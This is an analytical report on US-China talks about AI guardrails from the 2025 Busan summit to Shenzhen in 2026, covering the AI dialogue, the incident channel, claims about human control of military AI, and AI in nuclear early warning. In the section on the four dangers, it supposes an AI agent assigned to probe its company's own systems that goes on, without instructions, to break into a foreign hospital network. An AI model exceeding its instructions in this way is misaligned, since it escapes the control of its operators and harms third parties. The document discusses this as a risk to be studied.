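# US–China guardrails on military and general AI since the 2025 Busan summit

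## The risks at issue and the two governments' positions before Busan

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence and compete to stay ahead. Both have nuclear weapons. Since October 2025, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping have met four times, in Busan, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their talks have included AI guardrails. A guardrail here means an agreed limit or procedure for keeping AI from causing serious harm, whether or not it is legally binding.

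The two governments have so far agreed on some principles and a forum for talks, but have published no treaty. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi and Trump agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described that understanding in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The forum, established in September 2026, is the AI Dialogue, a series of official talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed then to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*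 (2026) reported.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen principle would work.

### The four dangers

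Officials and their advisers worry about four separate risks, and a rule that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The gravest risk is that a machine might influence the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear response. If software for sorting radar and satellite signals reported an incoming missile that did not exist, a president would still decide how to respond, but within minutes and based on a false alarm. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs in February 2026 that the American and Chinese governments were both building more AI into their nuclear systems and the systems connected to them, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

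One government might also mistake a machine's action for a deliberate order by the other. In a cyber example from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, reported by AsiaOne, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks. The other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has understood what happened. Physical combat carries the same risk. According to an article in China-US Focus, a battlefield running at machine speed could escape its human commanders' control, so that an isolated incident grows into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

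Third parties might also misuse advanced models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. A criminal group could use one to disrupt the global financial system. Bessent focused on this worry in his public comments during the Beijing summit of May 2026, when he spoke of a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets that emphasis as a way to give the two countries a common threat to discuss instead of their military rivalry. That seems right, because both governments can oppose terrorists without their militaries giving anything up.

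Finally, the people running an advanced model might lose control of it. For example, an AI agent assigned to probe a company's own computers for weak points might go on, without instructions, to break into a hospital network in the other country. The company may not yet know about the intrusion. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is concerned about military cases, in which an autonomous system malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's influence. The affected country might struggle to tell whether the act was accidental or ordered, so a loss of control can lead to the same misunderstanding as an automated counterattack.

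A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not address the hospital case, and keeping models away from criminals would not prevent a false missile warning.

### What the words mean

Much of what outsiders know about the leaders' meetings comes from readouts, which are each government's own published accounts. A readout binds nobody, and the other side's account may differ. For example, the two accounts of the Washington summit differ on what to call AI. White House officials announced that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI, and to hold an "SI Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported. The Chinese list of outcomes published by Xinhua includes the same dialogue and channel, but it uses "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement on a new name. This difference over a label matters little, but conflicting accounts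 of a military rule would matter a good deal more.

Judging by what has been published so far, the AI understandings between Washington and Beijing are political commitments, which are promises that leaders or governments make without a treaty or legal force. A government that breaks one may lose trust, but it breaks no law. Political commitments are attractive because they are quick to make. An American president can make one without the Senate's consent, though the next president can drop it just as quickly.

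Human control means a person's real power to decide on, refuse or stop a machine's action. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of forty targets is formally in charge but lacks this power in practice. The two governments have published no shared definition. Jiang has urged them to write one because otherwise each could use the same language to justify a different level of machine autonomy.

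American and Chinese experts ran into this problem early. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened specialists from both countries on AI and national security in Track 2 talks, which are meetings of non-officials whose ideas may reach governments. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams decided that they needed parallel American and Chinese glossaries so that each could tell precisely what the other meant. Since even specialists who had chosen to work together needed glossaries, the two presidents' brief statements on "human control" deserve some caution.

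A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that governments will misread each other's actions, without limiting their weapons. Hotlines and advance notices of missile tests are examples. The incident channel would be another, because it would let a government explain that an AI operation was an accident without restricting what AI either side builds.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and how much is needed depends on what the parties have promised. A hotline needs little, because the caller knows at once if nobody answers. A promise that a human will approve every major strike is harder to verify, because a rival sees only the strike and cannot tell from it whether a human approved it.

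### Who handles AI in each government

No single American office is responsible for AI arms control. The National Security Council (the president's security staff in the White House), the State Department and the Pentagon are among the bodies that handle national security policy on AI. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most prominent American voice on AI in the 2026 talks with China. On September 20, 2026, four days before the leaders were due to meet in Washington, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer held trade consultations with a Chinese team in New York. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) reports that they also discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue.

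According to the account from Fudan University, the Treasury's role is partly a matter of personnel. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, finished his term in March 2026 and moved to an advisory post. The two countries' trade and economic teams were already discussing AI before the Beijing summit, and Bessent led the American team. On this account, the arrangement had more to do with who was available than with any theory of how to negotiate about military technology. Bessent can announce that humans must take part in major military decisions, but the Pentagon would have to turn that principle into procedures for commanders.

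China's formal division of labor is clearer. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control is formally responsible for AI, along with nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and missiles. The ministry also tasks it with organizing negotiations on arms-control treaties and working with other departments on compliance. Its director general, Sun Xiaobo, is also Coordinator for AI Affairs. Sun spoke under that title at a meeting on AI and human development in August 2026, and in October led the Chinese delegation to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Chinese diplomats therefore have an office that can treat AI as another arms-control subject, with people who know how such agreements work.

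Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side of the separate trade channel and met Bessent and Greer in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", in the last sentence of a short report otherwise about trade. The two governments' officials are therefore poorly matched. The Chinese officials who know most about arms control would naturally deal with the State Department, while the American who has led on AI deals with China's trade negotiators. Neither of these Chinese groups commands troops. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and a rule on military AI would have little effect without its cooperation.

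### Woodside, November 2023

The official AI talks go back to a meeting between Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, which says the two leaders endorsed talks between their governments as a way to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. The announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), is barely longer than that sentence. It says they agreed to establish talks on AI but doesn't mention risk, safety or advanced systems.

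The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called this a modest result, noting that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear and that the Chinese statement was the vaguer of the two. The difference in wording was an early sign of trouble, because American officials had described talks about the dangers of AI, while the Chinese announcement left room for any AI topic, which could include American restrictions on China's access to the technology.

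At Woodside, Biden and Xi also restarted contacts between their armed forces, including high-level communication, regular meetings on defense policy and maritime safety, and telephone calls between regional commanders. These are classic confidence-building measures. The American readout covers them separately from AI, and the two subjects remained separate when the AI talks began.

### Geneva, May 2024

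The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Woodside. American officials told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables", as Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported. One official said the purpose was to reduce "the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict", which the official thought especially serious with AI, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Americans also planned to complain about China's use of AI.

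China's aims are harder to establish from official statements. Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said in the South China Morning Post (2024) that China believed it could gain insight and influence through international discussions even if the United States refused to cooperate on developing AI, and that it wanted to appear as a responsible power that could lead in global governance. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, though the Chinese readout fits it fairly well.

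Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team, which also included Commerce Department officials. Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate, linked the choice of technology officials as leaders to the American focus in such talks on concrete risks that the government could directly manage or regulate. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China. The Chinese team was broader, with officials from the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

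Neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, while a different part of the foreign ministry handles arms control. The participants in Geneva could therefore address the safety of advanced models in general, but they were poorly equipped to settle anything about weapons.

The envoys met behind closed doors, and each government published its own account. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the US side called for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and wanted to keep lines of communication open. In the Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China asked for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and protested against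 American "restrictions and pressure". Keaten and Chan, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, presented the two complaints together as a sign of tension between the governments over the technology. The only substantive agreements in the Chinese account were that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and that the two sides would keep working on what their leaders had settled in California.

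Geopolitechs summed up the result of the Geneva talks as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". That is accurate but a little unfair, since the Americans had said in advance that they were not seeking an agreement. Whether the parties meet again is a better test of a dialogue, and the Geneva talks did badly by that test. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed in November 2024, but according to Fudan University, the planned second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025.

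Chinese officials continued to make their case elsewhere. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. When Trump and Xi met in Busan the following month, the official dialogue on AI had been held once, seventeen months earlier.

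## What the leaders' meetings from Busan to Shenzhen produced

### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met at an air base in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, mainly to calm a trade war. Their announcements were mostly about tariffs and China's export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China's readout mentions AI only in a list of fields where Xi saw good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. Xi also said that the relevant departments should talk to each other more.

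The White House published a fact sheet on the deal on November 1. It covers rare earths, fentanyl, soybeans and tariffs, and its closest provision to AI is a Chinese commitment to end investigations of American chip companies. It does not mention an AI dialogue, military AI, or the statement on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden made in Lima a year earlier.

The Busan summit therefore produced no AI commitment. Xi's list was an invitation, and he grouped AI with practical matters that ministries handle together, such as catching fraudsters, rather than with military dangers.

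### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's trip to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. This time an American official, Bessent, raised AI in public and spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, released on May 17, mentions no such protocol and does not mention AI at all. It is otherwise quite detailed, giving the number of Boeing aircraft in China's initial order (200), the yearly value of the American farm goods that China would buy ($17 billion) and the number of American beef plants whose expired listings China had renewed (more than 400). It also covers subjects other than trade, including understandings on Iran and North Korea.

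An omission like this more likely means that the two sides had agreed on nothing than that they had kept an agreement private. In September they announced that they were establishing an AI dialogue, which would have been odd if they had already founded one in May. The Beijing summit produced more on trade than on AI, where the only public result was some remarks by the treasury secretary. Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in Beijing and put both into operation in Washington four months later, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

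In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that now frames the AI talks. Arms-control specialists usually use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. The two leaders apply it to their countries' whole relationship, including trade in soybeans. In May they said the relationship would rest on fairness and reciprocity, and in September they added respect.

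### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. On the day of the main talks, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). He added that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The same article cited a Bloomberg report that Trump expected no moves toward guardrails at the summit.

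Trump's post is poor evidence of what China wanted. On the same day, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi was urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Xi was plainly asking for more than leaving AI alone, but the two positions may have been closer than they sound, because a leader can call for safeguards in general without wanting limits on his own country's companies.

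The White House posted its fact sheet late on Friday, September 25, and China's Foreign Ministry published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day. AI is item 7 on the Chinese list. The table below compares the ministry's wording with the American wording that Yonhap quoted.

| Point | Chinese list | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the talks | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
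| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

The two versions are nearly identical except for the name of the technology, so officials almost certainly agreed on the wording before either government published it. The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore the best-documented AI commitments from any of the four meetings. After the 2024 Geneva talks, by contrast, the two governments published separate accounts with little in common.

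The remaining differences are small. In the American wording the dialogue already existed, while in the Chinese wording the two sides had agreed to set it up. "By November" would also have allowed an earlier meeting. Both versions refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place, probably the discussion of AI at the trade consultations in New York on September 20. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote on September 24 that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, though it was the first only without counting Geneva.

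The commitments are modest. The wording commits the governments to just one more exchange, although Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described the dialogue as regular. They can keep the promise to "exchange views" by attending. They have also promised to create a channel, without saying when it will open, who will run it or what counts as an incident. Neither promise restricts any model or weapon, so Trump could approve the text a day after saying he wanted to leave the technology where it was.

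American and Chinese officials then explained the outcome differently. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China had asked in Geneva for the United Nations to lead AI governance, so Kratsios was rejecting an idea Beijing had been promoting for some time.

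Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither Item 7 nor the sentences on AI that Yonhap quoted from the White House contain this pledge, though it resembles the protocol that Bessent discussed in May. Trump and Xi may well have discussed something like this, but a pledge described by one foreign minister at a briefing is weaker than one that both governments wrote down. Wang also said the leaders had pointed out that the two countries should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. That is hard to reconcile with American chip policy, which is designed to guard against China.

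The leaders' meeting produced one military item. Below its eight numbered points, the Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced faster work on military crisis communications, and that the detail about a memorandum came from the Chinese ministry. The Chinese text does not connect the memorandum with AI, but the memorandum could be as useful as the AI channel if an automated system caused a clash at sea, because commanders would be the first who needed to talk.

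Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. That is a fair reading, though in September most of the plans were still promises to set something up.

Trump argues that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he wants all American government documents to use the new term, Yonhap reported. By November the White House had changed a heading on its website from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI".

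### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two leaders met again on the afternoon of November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The public evidence for this meeting is much weaker than for Washington. Trump gave an account that day, and Bessent gave a more specific one the next day. China's readout supports parts of each account, but not the most important part.

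The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump. He told NBC that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence, that both had a strong interest in it and that they thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He described agreement that guardrails would be a good idea but no particular guardrail, which is less than the article's headline suggests. He said on the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology, so any minimum he had in mind was probably low.

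Bessent was more definite. Speaking to the business channel CNBC on November 20, he presented the understanding on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, AsiaOne reported. He described it in three different ways in the course of the interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
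- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part in a drone's decision to attack a single truck. Under the last, a person might only have to start the campaign, and drones could then choose trucks by themselves. Bessent did not say which actions would count as major. He also spoke of humans being "involved", which is a weaker requirement than human control.

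Xinhua published the Chinese account in two versions, a fuller one in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by Yang and Wang (2026), and a shorter one in English, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). In both, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the Chinese version only, Trump calls for more cooperation in agricultural products, energy and *chaoji zhineng*, a literal translation of "super intelligence". Xi's own remarks still use the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, so Beijing seems to regard the new name as Trump's.

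The Chinese version gives Xi's remarks, then Trump's, then what the two sides agreed. Both men mention AI in their remarks, but it is not in the agreed section. The only new decision in that section is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither version mentions a rule on military AI.

Xi's sentence about human control does very little to confirm what Bessent said. Xi was talking about AI in general and did not mention armed forces. He was also saying what the two countries should do, not what they had agreed to do. China had made the same appeal before. A Chinese diplomat told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI should remain under human control, and Xi repeated the appeal in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua would probably have printed the sentence whether or not Xi had accepted a new rule on military operations.

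However, a government can leave a rule out of a readout without denying it, since readouts are short and selective. Xi might have agreed to the principle in conversation before China's armed forces had approved any wording. The Chinese officials Yang and Wang named as present were Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, all civilians, though the list ends with the equivalent of "and others".

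China's own account of the 2024 Lima meeting included the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, so Beijing has published a commitment on military AI before. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also put their names to a written text on another military subject. Both facts count against the idea that China simply prefers not to write such commitments down.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin issued a peace declaration in Shenzhen at the first meeting of the leaders of the United States, China and Russia. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists nuclear risk reduction, energy, changes to the United Nations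 and the reach of the International Criminal Court among the subjects, but not AI.

Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026) reported that Trump, back in Washington, said the three countries had "formally agreed that nuclear conflict must never be allowed to happen". Putin was more restrained, saying the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. The document is thin, but anyone can read it and hold the three governments to its words, which nobody can do with the rule Bessent described.

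The American side of the Shenzhen record consists largely of interviews. After the Beijing and Washington summits, the White House had published fact sheets listing what the leaders had agreed. During the Shenzhen trip it published *ICYMI* (2026), a release promoting an interview that Trump gave to Fox News from the city, with super intelligence among the topics. The interview is unlikely to settle anything, because it apparently took place some hours before Trump met Xi. The White House posted the release on Thursday afternoon, Washington time, and said the interview took place "last night", which would have been Thursday morning in Shenzhen.

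Most likely, Trump and Xi talked about human control in general terms and agreed, and Bessent then described their understanding in more specifically military terms. That would explain why Trump said they had not discussed definitions, why Xi's appeal was worded generally, and why Bessent's description shifted as he spoke. The two sides may instead have reached a more explicit agreement that China has not published, since Bessent told CNBC directly that both agreed. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen was still attributing the understanding to the US government.

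A Chinese statement that used the word "military" would remove most of the doubt. Until then, the United States would have a weak case if it accused China of breaking the rule. American diplomats could quote their own treasury secretary, but Chinese diplomats could reply that Xi had spoken only of keeping AI under human control and that China's generals were doing so.

### The action plan and the Miami meeting

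The action plan is the only new joint decision Xinhua reported from Shenzhen. It is supposed to turn the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" into practical steps. Xi said the key to keeping relations on course was to act on what the two leaders had already agreed, and in the Chinese version he added that the two countries' teams had to keep communicating. Xinhua gave no deadline for the plan and did not say who would write it or whether it would cover AI.

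There is reason to expect the plan to cover AI, because it is meant to put the leaders' agreements into practice, and those reached in Washington include the dialogue and the incident channel. The plan could set a schedule for the dialogue and an opening date for the channel, neither of which the September texts provide.

The two sides could agree on a list of meetings more easily than on anything more ambitious, which would run into a disagreement over principles. Wang Yi said in September that "fairness" in the new relationship included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", Xinhua reported. But Bessent, in the interview in which he announced the military understanding, said that American AI labs needed to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using. If Chinese officials wrote Wang's definition into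 the plan, the Americans would have to reject it or accept a principle that their AI policy contradicts.

Including AI in a plan for the whole relationship also carries the risk that China could suspend AI talks over Taiwan. Wang's definition of "respect" covers each side's core interests, which for Beijing include Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan in the same Shenzhen conversation as AI. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. A plan that linked these subjects would make it easier for China to justify doing the same to AI talks.

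The first deadline has passed. In both September texts, the two governments promised another exchange on AI by the end of November. Yonhap took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, while ABC News described a dialogue specifically on AI scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither of Xinhua's accounts of their meeting mentions a session of the AI Dialogue. If the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange, the two governments met the deadline, possibly without a meeting of specialists.

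Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, though in September the two governments said only that each leader "intended" to attend the other's summit. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting. The two sides have yet to complete their planned tariff cuts or settle the future of their tariff truce, and AsiaOne reported that both issues would apparently be left for the Miami meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

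The G20 is unlikely to make progress on AI, because the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology, according to Stan. The two leaders' private meeting offers a better chance. The simplest useful result would be one sentence on military AI that both governments published in the same words, as they did for the dialogue in September.

### The commitments and their status

None of the items in this table is a treaty, and several are not political commitments either, because only one side has described them. The Busan summit is not in the table because it produced no commitment on AI.

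| Commitment | Source | Did both sides publish it? | Legal status | Sign that it was carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to keep advanced models from non-state actors (Beijing) | Bessent's public remarks | No; absent from the fact sheet by the White House | Proposal | No protocol in the September outcome on AI |
| AI Dialogue (Washington) | Chinese list, from China's Foreign Ministry; American fact sheet, quoted by Yonhap | Yes, in nearly the same words | Political commitment | Leaders discussed AI in November; Xinhua's accounts mention no session of the dialogue |
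| Incident channel (Washington) | The same two texts | Yes, in nearly the same words | Political commitment | Neither text gives an opening date |
| Use of the name "super intelligence" (Washington) | American fact sheet, reported by Yonhap | No; the Chinese list uses "AI" | Understanding described by one side | The White House uses the new name; Xi's remarks in Shenzhen do not |
| Joint prevention of misuse and abuse of AI (Washington) | Wang Yi's briefing, reported by Xinhua | No; absent from item 7 and from the American wording on AI | Understanding described by one side | Wang named no specific measures |
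| Military memorandum on crisis communication, not specific to AI (Washington) | Chinese list, from China's Foreign Ministry | Partly; ABC News credits the memorandum to China and faster work on crisis communications to both | Promise to conclude a memorandum | Due "as soon as possible", with no date |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Trump's NBC interview, reported by BigGo Finance | No; absent from the Chinese readout | Shared view described by one side | Trump said the leaders had not defined it |
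| Human involvement in major military operations (Shenzhen) | Bessent's CNBC interview, reported by AsiaOne | No; absent from the Chinese readout | Political commitment at most, and an oral one | Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen |
| Action plan for "strategic stability" (Shenzhen) | Chinese readout, from Yang and Wang and Xinhua | Published by China; no American text cited | Agreement to draft a plan | Xinhua gave no deadline and no contents |

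## Keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons

### The Lima statement

The clearest rule on military AI that both governments have published is one sentence about nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Trump returned to office, and according to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

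China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts the next morning. In the official readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" this need rather than "affirmed" it, but the rest of the wording is the same. The spokesperson's account posted a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), uses "affirmed". It also adds a call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing military AI, which is missing from the readout but appears in almost the same words in the American text.

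The texts match so closely that officials very probably agreed on the wording in advance. But the two governments did not issue a joint document, and they left "human control" undefined. The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, but it reads as an AI commitment because all three texts put it beside the leaders' remarks on AI.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese reluctance to hold nuclear arms talks and resistance to a public declaration of this kind. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) notes that in September 2024 China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, which came out of an international summit on military AI and stressed human control over nuclear use. Two months later, Xi accepted much the same principle in a meeting with Biden.

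Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would not explain the change. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he told reporters, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). "We had this agreement today." Saalman traces the statement to the Geneva talks in May. Beijing may also have objected to the forum more than to the principle. Saalman describes the military AI summits as Western-driven, whereas in Lima, China dealt with the United States as an equal.

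### Where AI can enter a nuclear decision

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process that starts with sensors. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. AI can help pick out a missile from the many other things that produce heat or a radar echo.

Officers then judge whether the warning signals amount to an attack. Software can combine the satellite and radar data and calculate how likely an attack is. If the officers take the warning seriously, military commanders and other advisers brief the leader on what is happening and how to respond. A language model could summarize the reports for this briefing, rank the options or predict the enemy's next move.

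The leader then decides. In the United States, the president alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, though senior officials and commanders give advice. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, holds that authority.

Next, the order has to be authenticated and sent. An American president uses secret codes to prove that the order is genuine, and launch crews check the coded message they receive against their own codes. In China, orders would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands, according to an American study that Saalman cites. AI could route these messages faster, but it could also help an intruder forge one. Finally, the crews launch the missiles. At this stage, software could adjust targets or prepare the weapons for firing.

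The Lima statement covers little beyond the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. US policy is broader. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The table compares the two.

| Step | Possible use of AI | Does the Lima statement apply? | Does the 2022 US policy apply? |
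|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Picking out missile launches from other signals | No | Yes, where critical to informing the president |
| Warning assessment | Estimating how likely an attack is | No | Yes |
| Advice | Summarizing reports, ranking options | No | Yes, where critical to informing the president |
| Leader's decision | Choosing whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication | Checking and sending the order | Unclear | Yes, as part of carrying out the decision |
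| Launch | Adjusting targets, preparing and firing missiles | Unclear | Yes, as part of carrying out the decision |

Even under the American policy, the human "in the loop" during warning assessment might only glance at a number on a screen and pass it on.

### A false alarm with a human in charge

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's armed forces says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes.

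Suppose that China has adopted launch on warning, the practice of firing back before incoming missiles explode. One night, its warning software mistakes faulty signals for 40 American missiles that would take 30 minutes to arrive. The alert reaches the command center after four minutes. Officers take ten minutes to assess it and gather the leaders, and launch crews would need eight minutes to receive an order and fire. That leaves the leaders eight minutes to decide. They see 40 tracks on a map, a confidence level of 97 percent and a neat summary of their options, and they order a launch.

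Humans made that decision, so China would have kept to the letter of the Lima statement. Its leaders would also believe they had honored their promise never to use nuclear weapons first, even though they had just started a nuclear war. An American president could have even less time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

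Software that warns of nuclear missile attacks is especially hard to test because nobody has data from a real one. Developers have to rely heavily on simulations, but a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The paper adds that people under pressure may rely too heavily on a model's recommendations because these seem more objective than human ones.

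Something similar happened in the Soviet Union, without modern AI. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning center south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and soon four more. Relations with Washington were very bad after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people on board.

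Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not picked up any missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket engines.

Petrov had no authority to launch nuclear weapons. His job was to assess the warning, a step the Lima statement does not cover. A government could therefore replace an officer like him with software and still comply with the statement.

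Petrov's case does not show that AI should stay out of early warning altogether. Another officer might have believed the satellite alarm, and better software might have recognized the reflections. Some Chinese scholars hope AI will bring such improvements. Saalman cites a 2022 article by an academic at Dalian Maritime University arguing that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgment less likely. But Petrov could compare the alarm with radar data from a separate system and was free to disbelieve the computer. An officer whose satellite and radar data had both passed through the same AI model would not have that independent check.

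### American rules and practice

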